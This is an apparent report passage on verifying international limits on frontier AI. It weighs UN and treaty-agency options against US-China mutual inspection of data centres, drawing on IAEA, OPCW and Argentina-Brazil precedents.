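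China supports a role for the UN. At the September meeting it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China has also started its own AI cooperation organisation, which Mills says had 29 signatories when it launched in July. None of this commits China to opening its data centres to foreigners. In the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, it argued for making on-site inspections harder to approve.

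Several smaller and middle-sized states have asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and by the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. No group of governments has come closer to proposing an AI verification body. But they ask members only to explore the idea, and the institution could enable verification just by approving methods for others to use.

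A smaller group met in Paris in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised common methods for evaluating models and supported independent evaluation by third parties. But national authorities would set or recognise the standards and oversee compliance, so the declaration does not create an international inspectorate.

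The White House accord is also a national arrangement, but its outside auditors could still help an international body. The IAEA requires each country to keep its own accounts of nuclear material and then checks them, so it doesn't have to count everything itself. An AI agency could similarly check samples of the auditors' work, as long as it could choose the samples and visit the buildings.

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk, through their AI dialogue and the channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical September announcements, neither of which mentions limits or inspections. Wu reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

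### Is a UN role workable?

Some opponents of a UN role object on principle. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises Kratsios for telling the UN in 2025 that it would not dictate American policy. On this view, elected governments should decide how to regulate AI, and an international body would give rivals a say in the rules for American companies. This is a serious objection to a UN regulator, but a weaker one to an inspectorate that only checked promises the United States had chosen to make. The United States accepted checks of that kind in the 1987 missile treaty.

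Others doubt that the UN could do the job even if everybody wanted it to. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects 1945, and that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. An even bigger obstacle is that a permanent member suspected of a violation could veto Council action against itself. UN members are also divided over who should make the rules. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57 (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

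A treaty agency would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need powerful governments to act on its findings. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) concludes from how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with violations that such agencies provide valuable information but depend on the great powers for enforcement. After the IAEA found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, Security Council sanctions led to negotiations and then to the 2015 deal. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the inspectors had not reported that Iran was breaking it. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger penalties in the Security Council.

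The American position makes a UN inspectorate for AI very unlikely in the near future. The Security Council could not create one over an American veto, and one created by the General Assembly would have no right to enter the data centres where most of the leading American models are trained. A treaty agency without the United States would also lack that right. The signatories of the September call could still found one, as Wan and colleagues suggest for military AI. Their model is the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which a coalition negotiated without waiting for the great powers and which 111 states have joined or signed. Governments can use a weapons ban to shame countries that stay out of it, but inspectors cannot check what a country is doing if it does not let them in.

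### What would mutual checks leave out?

Mutual inspection is easier to reconcile with Washington's statements because it gives no power to an international body. It also fits the evidence that two superpowers usually prefer their own inspectors. But other countries would have to trust the two powers' reports of the results.

Many states already feel excluded from AI governance. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no part in any of seven major initiatives on it. If a badly controlled AI system could harm people everywhere, these countries have as much reason as the United States and China to want to know whether the limits are working. They may also suspect that the two powers would overlook each other's violations when it suited both. If both wanted a slightly larger model, for example, they could quietly agree to ignore the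 limit, and nobody else would find out.

States may also be least willing to admit inspectors from a rival. The expertise that would help an American AI engineer recognise a violation in a Chinese data centre would also help them remember a valuable training method. A neutral agency could send an engineer from a third country, and the host could reject individuals it distrusted, as IAEA members can.

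Mutual inspection would not cover data centres in other countries either, unless those countries agreed. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States had missiles based in five western European countries, and each signed an agreement to let Soviet inspectors in. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which host data centres for foreign companies, could do the same. They might reasonably ask for access to the findings in return.

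Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with checks by an international agency. They had long been rivals, and both had run secret nuclear programmes. In 1991 they created a joint body through which their inspectors check each other's nuclear plants. They also signed an agreement that lets the IAEA inspect the plants and reach its own conclusions. Each country can therefore rely on its own inspectors to check the other, and the rest of the world can rely on the IAEA instead of either country.

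None of these sources proposes this arrangement for AI, but it could be adapted. American and Chinese inspectors would do the most sensitive work in each other's data centres. A small agency with staff from other countries would join some of the visits, keep sealed copies of the records, tell all its members whether the limits had been kept, and inspect data centres elsewhere. However, Argentina and Brazil had begun to reconcile several years before they let each other's inspectors in, and other countries were pressing both to accept inspections. The United States and China would have to accept the agency's staff voluntarily.

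If Washington objects to even a small agency, the two powers could begin with mutual checks and set a date in the agreement for deciding whether to admit one. Meanwhile, other states could build the parts of a verification system that need nobody's consent. Krawec considers an open-source database the most practical of these. The IAEA has one that searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media twice a day, and analysts assigned to particular countries check the results. Independent researchers could run a similar database for AI, with records of chip shipments and new data centres. Countries outside the agreement could then compare what Washington and Beijing told them with some evidence of their own.
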